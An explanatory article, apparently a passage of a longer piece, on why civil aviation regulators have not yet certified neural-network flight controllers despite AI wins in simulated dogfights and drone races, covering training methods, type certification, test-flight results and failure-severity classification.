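# Why aviation certification delays learned flight control, even where AI outperforms human pilots

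## Learned flight controllers and the approval an aircraft needs

A flight controller is the part of an aircraft, today mostly software, that moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engines to carry out a decision about where to go. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually of a neural network, instead of from rules that engineers wrote. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training searches for weights that give good results. Learned controllers have beaten human pilots in simulated air combat and in drone races. In May 2024, one flew a modified F-16 in a mock dogfight with the US Air Force secretary aboard. Les Abend, a retired airline pilot, judged from press reports that the contest was a draw.

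The test is different in civil aviation, where a regulator has to approve the design of a new airliner before the aircraft can carry passengers. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and four neighbouring countries.

### The layers of flight control

The Embraer E195-E2, a twin-engined regional jet built in Brazil, is a convenient example. It is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail.

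The fastest layer is stabilisation, which engineers also call the inner loop. Suppose a gust pushes the nose up. Sensors measure the pitch rate q, the speed at which the nose is rising, and the computer compares it with the rate q* that the pilot or autopilot has asked for. It then moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, by an amount that in textbook form is

elevator movement = K₁ × (q* − q) + K₂ × (the same error, summed over time)

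and repeats the calculation tens of times a second. Real control laws have more terms, but the family is the same. Engineers choose the gains K₁ and K₂, vary them with airspeed and height, and can write down why each has the value it has.

The autopilot is the layer above the inner loop, and it holds a height, heading or speed by setting the inner loop's pitch and roll targets. The next layer is guidance, where a flight management computer turns the planned route into a path and sets the autopilot's next target. The top layer is tactical decisions, such as going round a thunderstorm or abandoning a landing, and on an airliner the crew makes most of these. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), an article published by the engineering society SAE, describes the same division of labour, with fly-by-wire and digital engine control handling the lower functions while pilots keep navigation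 and decisions.

Conventional software handles the lower three layers well and is taking on more of the work above them. On 30 September 2026 the FAA approved Garmin Autoland, which can land an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated, for the Epic E1000 AX turboprop, as Comoglio (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*. News followed in December that Brazil's regulator, ANAC, had certified an automatic take-off system on the E195-E2, the first on a commercial aircraft according to Szondy (2026), in *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff*. An automatic system need not be learned, and take-off suits written rules: keep to the centreline, raise the nose at a calculated speed, hold a target pitch. More broadly, according to the SAE article, older technologies can already achieve most of the functions needed for full autonomy.

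Hand-written rules are inadequate for perception, where someone would have to specify what a distant aircraft looks like in a camera image. Joby Aviation, a developer of electric air taxis, reserves machine learning for this kind of task. At an industry panel covered by Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, Joby's Jean-Guillaume Durand said that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use it: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The rest use classical methods. An applicant who wants a neural network in the inner loop of a regional jet is therefore competing with software that works and that regulators know how to approve.

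### Training a controller, and freezing it

Supervised learning needs examples with the right answers attached. The Air Current, an aviation news service, gives the case of a traffic detector trained on images that people have labelled as aeroplanes, birds or drones. For a controller, an example would pair a flight state s (speed, height, attitude, rates of rotation) with the command a that a good pilot or an existing controller gave in that state. Write the network as a function π with weights w, which turns a state into a command. The training program then looks for the weights that make

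the average of (π(s; w) − a)² over all the examples

as small as possible. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it, and starts again. The result is an imitation of the teacher, closest where the examples were dense. Nothing in the method gives much reason to expect better flying than the teacher's.

Reinforcement learning does without the answers. Engineers build a simulator of the aircraft and define a reward, a score for each moment of flight: points for holding the path or getting behind an opponent, say, and a heavy penalty for hitting the ground. The network flies, badly at first. The training program notes which commands tended to come before good scores and adjusts the weights to make those commands likelier. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected value of

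r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The training happens in a simulator because it takes a great many crashes. It can turn up manoeuvres that no pilot taught, which is why the controllers that win contests have mostly come from it. The price is that nobody, at any stage, has said what the right command was in a given state. Engineers wrote the simulator and the reward, and a mistake in either one ends up in the weights.

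With both methods, engineers normally stop the training and freeze the network's weights before installation. On the panel that Evans covered, Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace described the resulting behaviour as "Same input, same output every time." This repeatability is useful, but it doesn't make the network predictable, because two slightly different inputs can still lead to quite different commands, and nobody will have tested every possible input.

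The alternative is online learning, in which the weights keep changing in flight, perhaps to adapt to a damaged wing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, calls fixed networks "learned" AI and those that keep changing "learning" AI. A developer can test a fixed network before anyone flies with it, but online learning has no final version to test, so the developer would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a lower-priority research topic. A company could instead record data in service, retrain on the ground and install an updated network, but the FAA expects each new version to go through safety assurance again. Durand hoped for a way to update models periodically without full recertification, but said that regulators and industry had yet to define one. According to The Air Current, the first certification projects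 concern frozen models.

### What a type certificate covers

The textbook *Airworthiness* defines a type certificate as the document in which an authority states that an applicant has shown that a type design complies with all applicable requirements. The type design includes the drawings and specifications that fix the aircraft's configuration. A learned controller's weights would presumably be part of that configuration, just as the shape of the wing is, so a controller that changed its weights in flight would no longer match the approved design.

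EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides a similar process into seven phases because its list includes approval of the factory. A company might want to certify a new regional jet with a neural network in the inner control loop.

1. The company briefs the regulator on the design and applies.
2. The regulator settles the certification basis, the set of rules that this design must meet. For large aeroplanes in Europe it starts from a code called CS-25. Where a feature is novel and the code has a gap, the regulator adds special conditions.
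3. The company proposes a means of compliance for each rule, meaning a method such as a test, an analysis or a simulation for showing that the aircraft meets it. The regulator has to accept the proposals.
4. The company produces the evidence. The regulator reviews documents, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests.
5. If the evidence satisfies the regulator, it issues the type certificate. The company needs a separate production certificate to manufacture the aircraft in series under FAA rules.

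Type certification is slow even for conventional aircraft. EASA's *From idea to the sky* says it usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft. The Airbus A321XLR was derived from an existing airliner, and its main novelty was a fuel tank built into the fuselage, but it still took more than 400 joint meetings of technical experts, 900 hours of test flying on three aircraft and over 500 certification documents. Adding a learned controller to an already certified aircraft does not avoid this process, because a major design change needs an amended or supplemental type certificate, as the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains. Even with a type certificate, an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it may fly.

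A pilot's licence rests on a different kind of evidence. An examiner watches a candidate fly for an hour or two, asks questions, and on that basis passes the candidate to fly in conditions the test didn't cover. This works because examiners have long experience of people and can guess fairly well how someone who copes with one engine failure will handle another. For now, the FAA does not let a learned controller pass on the same terms, even if it flies better than licensed pilots. One principle of the FAA's roadmap is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human, on the grounds that its modes and malfunctions differ from a person's and that responsibility has to rest with the designer.

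Experimental and military test flights can show that a learned controller works, and how well, but they do not count as a finding that a design complies with the rules for civil transport. Regulators let developers fly research aircraft under restrictions without showing compliance with the full rules for passenger service, and the FAA encourages companies to gain experience with AI this way. Military test aircraft such as the F-16 fly under the armed forces' own authority.

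A learned controller might outfly every licensed pilot and still have no route to approval, while regulators routinely approve autopilots that could not win a dogfight. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the FAA and moderated the panel, explained why: "The challenge isn't proving performance. It's proving predictability." The FAA gives a more specific reason. Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, but the makers of a trained system cannot explain its design in that way. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance."

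### Certified aircraft in 2026

As far as the public record shows, no civil type-certified aircraft uses a learned controller to fly. Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, online by July 2026, reports that commercial aviation "has not handed flight-critical decisions to machine-learning systems." This is a journalist's summary rather than a regulator's record, but European policy makes it credible. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, September 2025) reported that EASA would at first accept machine learning only in components below the two most safety-critical grades, and only if training was supervised and finished before installation. Failure of the inner control loop of a fly-by-wire jet can cause the loss of the aircraft, so a neural network there would almost certainly fall in the excluded grades.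 One trained by reinforcement learning would also fail the requirement for supervised training.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in entertainment systems. That was probably a little too sweeping. An executive of the avionics maker Avidyne told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had already analysed engine data, though never in a real-time, critical role. The FAA also classifies the method behind the risk models in ACAS X as machine learning. ACAS X is the newest standard for the collision-avoidance equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend. The review's claim does hold for flight control, and low demand may be part of the reason. In its survey of 70 research papers, only three of the applications were critical enough for a failure to rate as hazardous.

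Since then three projects have moved forward, and in all of them the pilot does the flying.

- **Cruise altitude.** Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising level, in place of a heavier conventional calculation. The FAA and Collins agreed how the company could show compliance. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, and the paper records the agreement without saying that the product is in service.
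- **Traffic detection.** Daedalean, a Swiss company, has trained networks to spot other aircraft in camera images. In June 2025 it had finished two of four audits with the FAA and EASA and expected certification by the end of that year, according to AINonline's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025). That October the pilots' association AOPA could still write that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation.
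- **Runway overrun.** Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named systems that warn of a runway overrun as a likely first approval in Europe, ahead of traffic detection.

EASA published its first proposed regulations for AI in November 2025 and extended its guidance to reinforcement learning in June 2026, but by September the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses to public comments (Matt Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). In 2024, the FAA estimated that, with focused research, the United States and Europe might have common methods for highly critical fixed networks in three to five years.

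Learned software may affect the flight path sooner by informing an autopilot than by flying the aircraft itself. Avidyne and Daedalean intend eventually to connect their traffic detector to an autopilot so that the aircraft can avoid a collision. A neural network would report where the other aircraft is, and the autopilot would fly the manoeuvre.

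## Reading the results in which AI beats human pilots

Learned controllers flew in a simulated air-combat tournament in 2020 and have flown in indoor drone races and modified F-16s since 2022. The tournament and the races produced published scores against human pilots. The F-16s have flown successfully with crews aboard, but the US government keeps the results of their mock combat against people secret. So far, no public result shows a learned controller both beating a human pilot and flying a jet safely.

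### The simulated dogfights of 2020

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn close-range air combat, as a cheap first stage of its larger Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the organisers' side, since its authors worked for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator. Eight teams trained controllers to fly a simulated F-16 and entered them in a three-day final in August 2020. Heron Systems' controller won, beating Lockheed Martin's entry by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's controller won all five of their fights, which began from neutral positions, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft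 first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, before losing that one too.

The rules explain a good deal of this. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the Lockheed entry, an aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a cone 2 degrees wide projecting from its nose. The opponent had to be at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet, and the damage per second was

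(3000 − d) / 2500

which is 1 at 500 feet and nothing at 3,000. An aircraft won when its opponent's health ran out or its opponent dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight still going after 300 seconds was a draw. Neither side had to fire a shot, so the scoring rewarded precise pointing. The controllers could correct their aim 50 times a second, and they received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. The organisers designed Banger's display to offer matching information, but a person has to read a display. DeMay and colleagues themselves list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the contest.

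GTRI, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which had its own entry in the trials, cautioned that Heron's controller won with difficult head-on shots that fighter pilots do not typically take, and that pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. However, the Lockheed entry, which was built separately, also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, so the sweep was not peculiar to Heron's software. The trials could not test how either controller would have done with a radar's uncertain picture of the opponent.

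Pope and colleagues also reported a problem with repeatability, which bears more directly on certification than the score does. When they ran the same network with the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor from the one used in training, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 commands a second, these differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and fixed the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two. A network with fixed weights can therefore give different outputs for the same input on different hardware.

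In 300 evaluation fights, the version that Lockheed entered never lost by flying below the 1,000-foot floor. A version of the same design with one day less of training did so three times. Counts this small could easily be luck. The developers could disregard such losses because flying below the floor in the simulation meant losing only one fight.

### Drone races

Drone racing moved learned controllers into physical flight, where a crash destroys at most a small drone. Human pilots race by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In June 2022, Swift, an autonomous racer from the University of Zurich, flew against three human champions on a track built in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport (date and place from the University of Zurich's *Drone race*). Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe the conditions in *Champion-level drone racing using deep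 reinforcement learning*. The track had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first to finish three laps won. The humans had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion.

Swift won 15 of the 25 races, beating Alex Vanover in five of nine, Thomas Bitmatta in four of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six of nine. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a human with a clear lead could slow down and fly safely.

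Swift worked only from its own camera and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. One neural network found the gates' corners in the camera image, and conventional software compared them with a stored map of the track to estimate the drone's position. A second, small network turned that estimate into a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands that a human racing pilot sends. Lower-level software, called the inner loop, still converted these commands into motor speeds, so Swift replaced only the pilot.

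Kaufmann and colleagues list ways in which the contest was not perfectly even. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert humans, and it could sense accelerations that a pilot sitting on the ground cannot feel. The humans had a camera with four times the refresh rate. They could also hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flew, which nobody had trained Swift to do. Swift's perception could also fail if a change in lighting altered the look of the track enough.

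The best argument for learning in these results is its advantage over conventional software. The Zurich group also tested conventional methods, which plan a path and then track it using a mathematical model of the drone. In an idealised simulation, these matched or beat Swift. With realistic noise and aerodynamics, they did far worse, and none reached a competitive lap time. Learning helped where the drone was close to its physical limits and the engineers' model was wrong. An airliner in normal service stays far from its limits, so learning may help a regional jet much less.

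The organisers of a new race series in Abu Dhabi made the conditions harder in April 2025. They built the drones, allowed only one camera and one set of inertial sensors, and banned external systems for measuring position. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how their team from Delft University of Technology won. Their drone reached about 100 km/h on a course of two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The AI entrants varied widely in ability. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the software of another entrant, which reached 43.2 km/h in the same time trial.

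Unlike Swift's controller, the Delft controller had no conventional inner loop. Its network of three layers with 64 neurons each sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Of the results here, this is the closest to the neural network that an applicant might want in the inner loop of a jet, but it flew a 966-gram aircraft.

In the knockout rounds, the Delft drone beat three human world champions in a row. The organisers' results show a cross instead of a time for each human in those heats, and for the drone as well in the final. A cross presumably marks an unfinished run, in which case the humans crashed or stopped rather than losing by tenths of a second. Robin Ferede, of the Delft team, told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that the drone crossed the line first, which is hard to reconcile with its missing time in the final. The drone was certainly fast. It took 16.59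 seconds in the semi-final, and the pilot it beat there took 19.71 in a later heat. Two other AI teams lost to humans in the quarter-finals.

The team also changed the drone's network, using one version in the quarter-final and a retrained, faster one in the next two rounds. Ferede described making adjustments between runs. Race engineers can make such changes without the new safety assurance that the FAA expects for every update.

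A human won the second championship, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), published on the website of the institute whose drone lost, describes a best-of-nine final between the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from TII Racing. The drone often led early in a heat and sometimes then crashed. At four wins each, it clipped a gate and could not recover. The same team's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, on what DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) describes as a clear track. The result does not show that the machines had got worse since 2025, because both the drone and the human opponent were different. It is consistent with Swift's losses, most of which were also crashes.

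### Fighter jets with crews aboard

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can change how it handles or fly it. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several days of flights against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard to take control if necessary.

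By September 2023 the aircraft was fighting mock battles with a real F-16 flown by a person. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined closing speed. The safety pilots could disengage the AI with an independent switch but never used it during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), engineers could load a change while the jet was waiting to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of the controller in the air.

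Nobody has announced a winner of the ACE dogfights. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presents them as a first and gives no score. Defense One reported that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, withheld the win–loss ratio for "national security reasons" and said the purpose was to show that such controllers could be tested safely. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, defined trust as meeting the objectives of the dogfight while complying with the safety norms that pilots learn. The flights succeeded by that measure, but they do not show whether the controller outfought the pilot.

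The flight with Air Force secretary Frank Kendall aboard is no better on this point. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the X-62A manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. Abend's draw was not an official score. The X-62A also completed all 14 of its test points in flights in September 2024, but *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a human pilot was flying. Those flights tested software that kept the aircraft within safety limits while the pilot deliberately pushed against them.

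Three sets of flights in 2026 extended what the AI did, without testing it against a human:

- On 23 February, Lockheed Martin announced missile-evasion flights on the X-62A. As Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026) describes them, the AI received a warning of a simulated missile launch, chose a response and flew it, through more than 100 test points, while a safety crew stood ready to intervene. No missile flew, so success meant performing a suitable manoeuvre within the aircraft's limits.
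- In April the X-62A made 27 interceptions over eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. This time an infrared sensor on the jet tracked a real T-38 trainer, and the AI steered into an intercept position using that data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) adds that integrating the AI with the aircraft and testing it on the ground took three months. Twenty-seven interceptions are a short record from which to estimate a rate of failure.
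- On 16 July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown an F-16 from the VENOM project, which fits standard jets with an autonomy kit and leaves their core software unchanged. The pilot stays in the cockpit and moves between human and AI control with a switch. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in real combat.

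By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next step was combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The record is strong evidence that a learned controller can handle a high-performance jet. But all the X-62A and VENOM flights described here had a person aboard, and most compared the AI only with its own test plan.

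| Test | What the controller received | Who could take over | What counted as success | Result against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Exact state of both aircraft | Nobody (simulation) | Opponent's health at zero, or opponent below 1,000 feet | AI won 5–0 |
| Swift, 2022 | Onboard sensors and a track map | Nobody aboard | First to finish three laps | AI won 15 of 25 |
| Abu Dhabi, 2025 | One camera, inertial sensors and a gate map | Nobody aboard | First to finish two laps | AI won all three heats |
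| Abu Dhabi, 2026 | Onboard cameras and sensors | Nobody aboard | Most wins in nine heats | Human won 5–4 |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Largely simulated sensor data | Two pilots aboard | Safe conduct of the tests | Secret |
| X-62A missile evasion, 2026 | Warning of a simulated launch | Safety crew aboard | Suitable manoeuvre within limits | No human comparison |
| X-62A interceptions, 2026 | Live infrared tracking | Crew aboard | Reaching an intercept position | No human comparison |
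| VENOM F-16, 2026 | Not stated by DARPA | Pilot, by a switch | AI in control of the flight | No human comparison |

### The gap between simulation and flight

All of these controllers did most or all of their training in simulation, so their developers had to find out how far to trust the simulator. After the first X-62A flights, Hefron said that the team had met no major problems but had seen "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and that this was to be expected. After the 2023 dogfights, he told reporters that gaps remained. DARPA's announcements do not describe the size or nature of these differences.

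Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from manoeuvres that could break a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live flights, but the article gives no score for the AI after the change.

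The racing teams disclosed more. Delft first trained its networks by supervised learning, on examples of mathematically optimal flight. These networks flew perfectly in simulation but crashed the real drone, because the simulator did not reproduce the drone's true behaviour, and improving the model never fully fixed this. The team switched to reinforcement learning and varied the simulated drone's properties during training, such as thrust, drag and motor response, in most cases by 40 or 50 per cent either way. A network that can fly all those simulated drones has a fair chance of flying the real one, whose exact properties nobody knows.

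The simulator predicted speed better than it predicted crashes, which is awkward for certification. Bahnam and colleagues found that the average simulated time for the course closely matched the time in real flight. In tests with 30 per cent variation, the networks succeeded on roughly 90 per cent of simulated runs, but the simulator left out errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which caused some of the real crashes. The network that won the time trial completed five of its seven real flights. In both crashes, vibration and hard turns had pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the position estimate went wrong within moments. After the software was improved to handle those moments, the network completed all three of its flights.

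The Zurich group measured the gap instead. It flew Swift's drone round the real track while cameras in the hangar recorded its exact position, then compared the recording with the sensors' estimates and the simulator's predictions. It fitted statistical models to the differences, added them to the simulator and continued the training. The corrections depended on that particular track, drone and set of sensors. Such measurements can matter a lot to performance. The later system described in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena that had the measuring equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in one that did not.

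Lockheed Martin is more confident about its jets. Its engineers checked the missile-evasion AI in a detailed simulator tuned to the X-62A, and Army Recognition reports that the manoeuvres transferred consistently to real flight. Students at the Test Pilot School wrote algorithms to measure how closely the simulator matched real flight, but the article gives no figures.

### Conditions that the tests left out

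Neither the scores nor the successful flights cover much of what a passenger aircraft meets in service.

- Sensor failure. The Delft team met it by accident: a faulty camera cable corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten flights, two of which ended in crashes. The drone could finish the course with half its images ruined, which is impressive. The published accounts of the F-16 flights describe no test in which the AI had to fly on a false airspeed or a failed sensor.
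- Icing. Ice adds weight and drag and makes a wing stall sooner, so the aircraft stops behaving like the one in the simulator. The drones raced indoors, and none of the accounts of the jets mentions ice.
- Mixed traffic. In the jet tests the AI typically met one other aircraft, with a crew who knew the plan. An airliner shares the sky with light aircraft and drones, under instructions from air traffic control. The drones struggled even with each other. In 2025 the fast Delft drone, which had no means of detecting others, flew into a competitor. In a four-drone race in 2026 two clipped gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.
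- Rare events. An engine failure during an abandoned landing, or a sudden change of wind close to the ground, is unlikely to turn up in a few dozen flights unless somebody arranges it.
- Years of service. The longest of these campaigns lasted months, and the races a few days. Even in that time the Delft team found that the angle of the drone's camera shifted after an impact, a modification or a repair. After each crash or repair they flew the course with a slower, safer network and used the images to recalibrate the camera before racing again.

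## Classifying what happens if the controller fails

The contests and test flights show how well learned controllers fly when they work, but an applicant for a type certificate has to start with what happens when a system fails. Early in the design, engineers write a functional hazard assessment, which lists what the aircraft's systems do and how the aircraft and the people in it would be affected if each function stopped or went wrong. These effects determine how rare each failure has to be and how rigorously the company has to develop the system.

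### The functional hazard assessment

Suppose engineers are assessing pitch control on a regional jet with a neural network in its inner control loop. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, a revision of the European code for large aeroplanes, lists ways flight controls can fail. A surface may stop responding, move by itself to an extreme position (a runaway), oscillate, or lose part of its travel. EASA includes malfunctioning computers among the causes of a runaway, and an unstable control loop among the causes of oscillation. For each kind of failure, the engineers consider the phase of flight, the weather, what the crew would notice and what the crew could do about it, then rate the effect.

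The rating depends on what happens when the controller goes wrong, so its internal design and its skill make no difference. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one accepted way to comply, states that failure conditions at the level of the whole aircraft do not depend on how engineers implement the functions. A neural network and a formula with two gains therefore get the same rating if each has full control of the same elevator.

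Classifying what happens if a learned controller fails is easier than the later steps of certification, since engineers can often do it without understanding how the system works. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

The difficulty starts with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers trace what each possible fault in a component would do to the system. The FAA warned in its AI roadmap that the anomalous behaviour of an AI component "may not be identified, or even identifiable." For such uncertainty, the 2024 circular offers the cautious option of assuming that every failure mode produces the failure condition in question. For a neural network, that would mean assuming it could send any command within its authority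 at the worst possible moment. The rating then depends almost entirely on how much control authority the network has.

### Five classes, five limits

The US rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, limits how often a failure condition may happen according to its severity. The table adds the numbers from the FAA's circular and the usual development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous development must be.

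| Failure condition | Effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly less safety margin or more work; possible injuries | Not in the life of each aircraft, but several times across a number of them | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
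| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | About 1 in a billion | A |

A failure that prevents the aircraft from continuing to a safe landing normally counts as catastrophic, however many people die. The European rule, CS 25.1309, sets the same limits. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought the US rule close to the European text, and most of the remaining differences are in wording.

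The probability limit suits parts that break at random, at rates engineers can estimate, while the DAL guards against mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA calls these mistakes errors and does not count them as failures, although they can cause failures. If a network runs exactly as installed and commands a dive, no part has broken. The mistake presumably happened in training, which is part of development, so the DAL is the main protection against it. The FAA accepts this approach because nobody can test every state of a complex system. The letters have no failure rates attached, so DAL A does not mean one error in a billion hours. Engineers assign the letters with the help of an industry practice, ARP4754B, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives further advice on using it.

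A second requirement for catastrophic failure conditions is that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause one. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. Three computers running the same trained network would protect the aircraft against a burnt-out chip, but not against a flight state in which the network gives a wrong command, because all three would give the same command.

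### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA tells it, the British regulator reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10 per cent of them came from the aircraft's systems, so a new design should keep severe accidents from that cause below 10⁻⁷ per hour.
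3. Adding up every catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft was impractical. The regulator therefore assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share.

The limit for each condition is then

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The first two inputs are rough estimates, and the third is little more than a convenience. An older European advisory text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, states that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because, combined with designs that tolerate failures, they have produced acceptable safety in service.

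To illustrate the limits, suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to happen 0.06 times, so there is about a 6 per cent chance that it ever happens. At 10⁻⁷ it would be expected about six times, which fits "a few times in the life of the whole fleet". At 10⁻⁵ it would be expected 600 times, affecting 60 per cent of the aircraft if it never happened twice on the same one.

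The FAA does not treat one in a billion as a pass mark. A calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ may still count as "on the order of" one in a billion, but even a much lower rate is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. These probability values are also not targets for accident rates.

### Three designs for a regional jet

Suppose first that the network replaces the inner loop and can move the elevator through its full travel. A nose-down runaway at 200 feet above the runway would crash the jet within seconds, and full elevator at high speed could break the structure. The pilot may be unable to help, because the stick sends its signals to the same computers, and the network would still control the elevator unless the engineers had provided a separate path. The failure condition is catastrophic, so the limit is one in a billion, no single failure may cause it, and the network is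 assigned DAL A. A separate rule on flight controls, 14 CFR 25.671, also requires the aircraft to be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure in the flight control system, except physical jams, which have their own test.

A failure's rating depends heavily on the system's authority, meaning how far it can move the controls. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) includes sample ratings for light aircraft that fly on instruments. An autopilot malfunction that occurs without warning is rated major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis, such as pitch, hazardous if it has limited authority over several axes, and catastrophic if it has unlimited authority.

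The applicant could try to lower the failure's severity rating by keeping a conventional inner loop and limiting the network's correction to, say, two degrees of elevator. If the conventional loop could cancel the worst of these corrections, the rating might fall to major and the software's assurance level to DAL C. But learned controllers have performed better than conventional ones close to the physical limits of flight, so the restriction that makes the network easier to approve may also remove much of the reason for using it.

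In the second design, the network chooses heights, headings and speeds and passes them to a conventional autopilot. Simple software rejects any target that would need more than 25 degrees of bank, a descent faster than 1,500 feet per minute or a speed near the stall. These limits prevent violent manoeuvres, but they do not stop a gentle descent in the wrong place. An aircraft 3,000 feet above the ground can reach it in two minutes without exceeding the descent limit.

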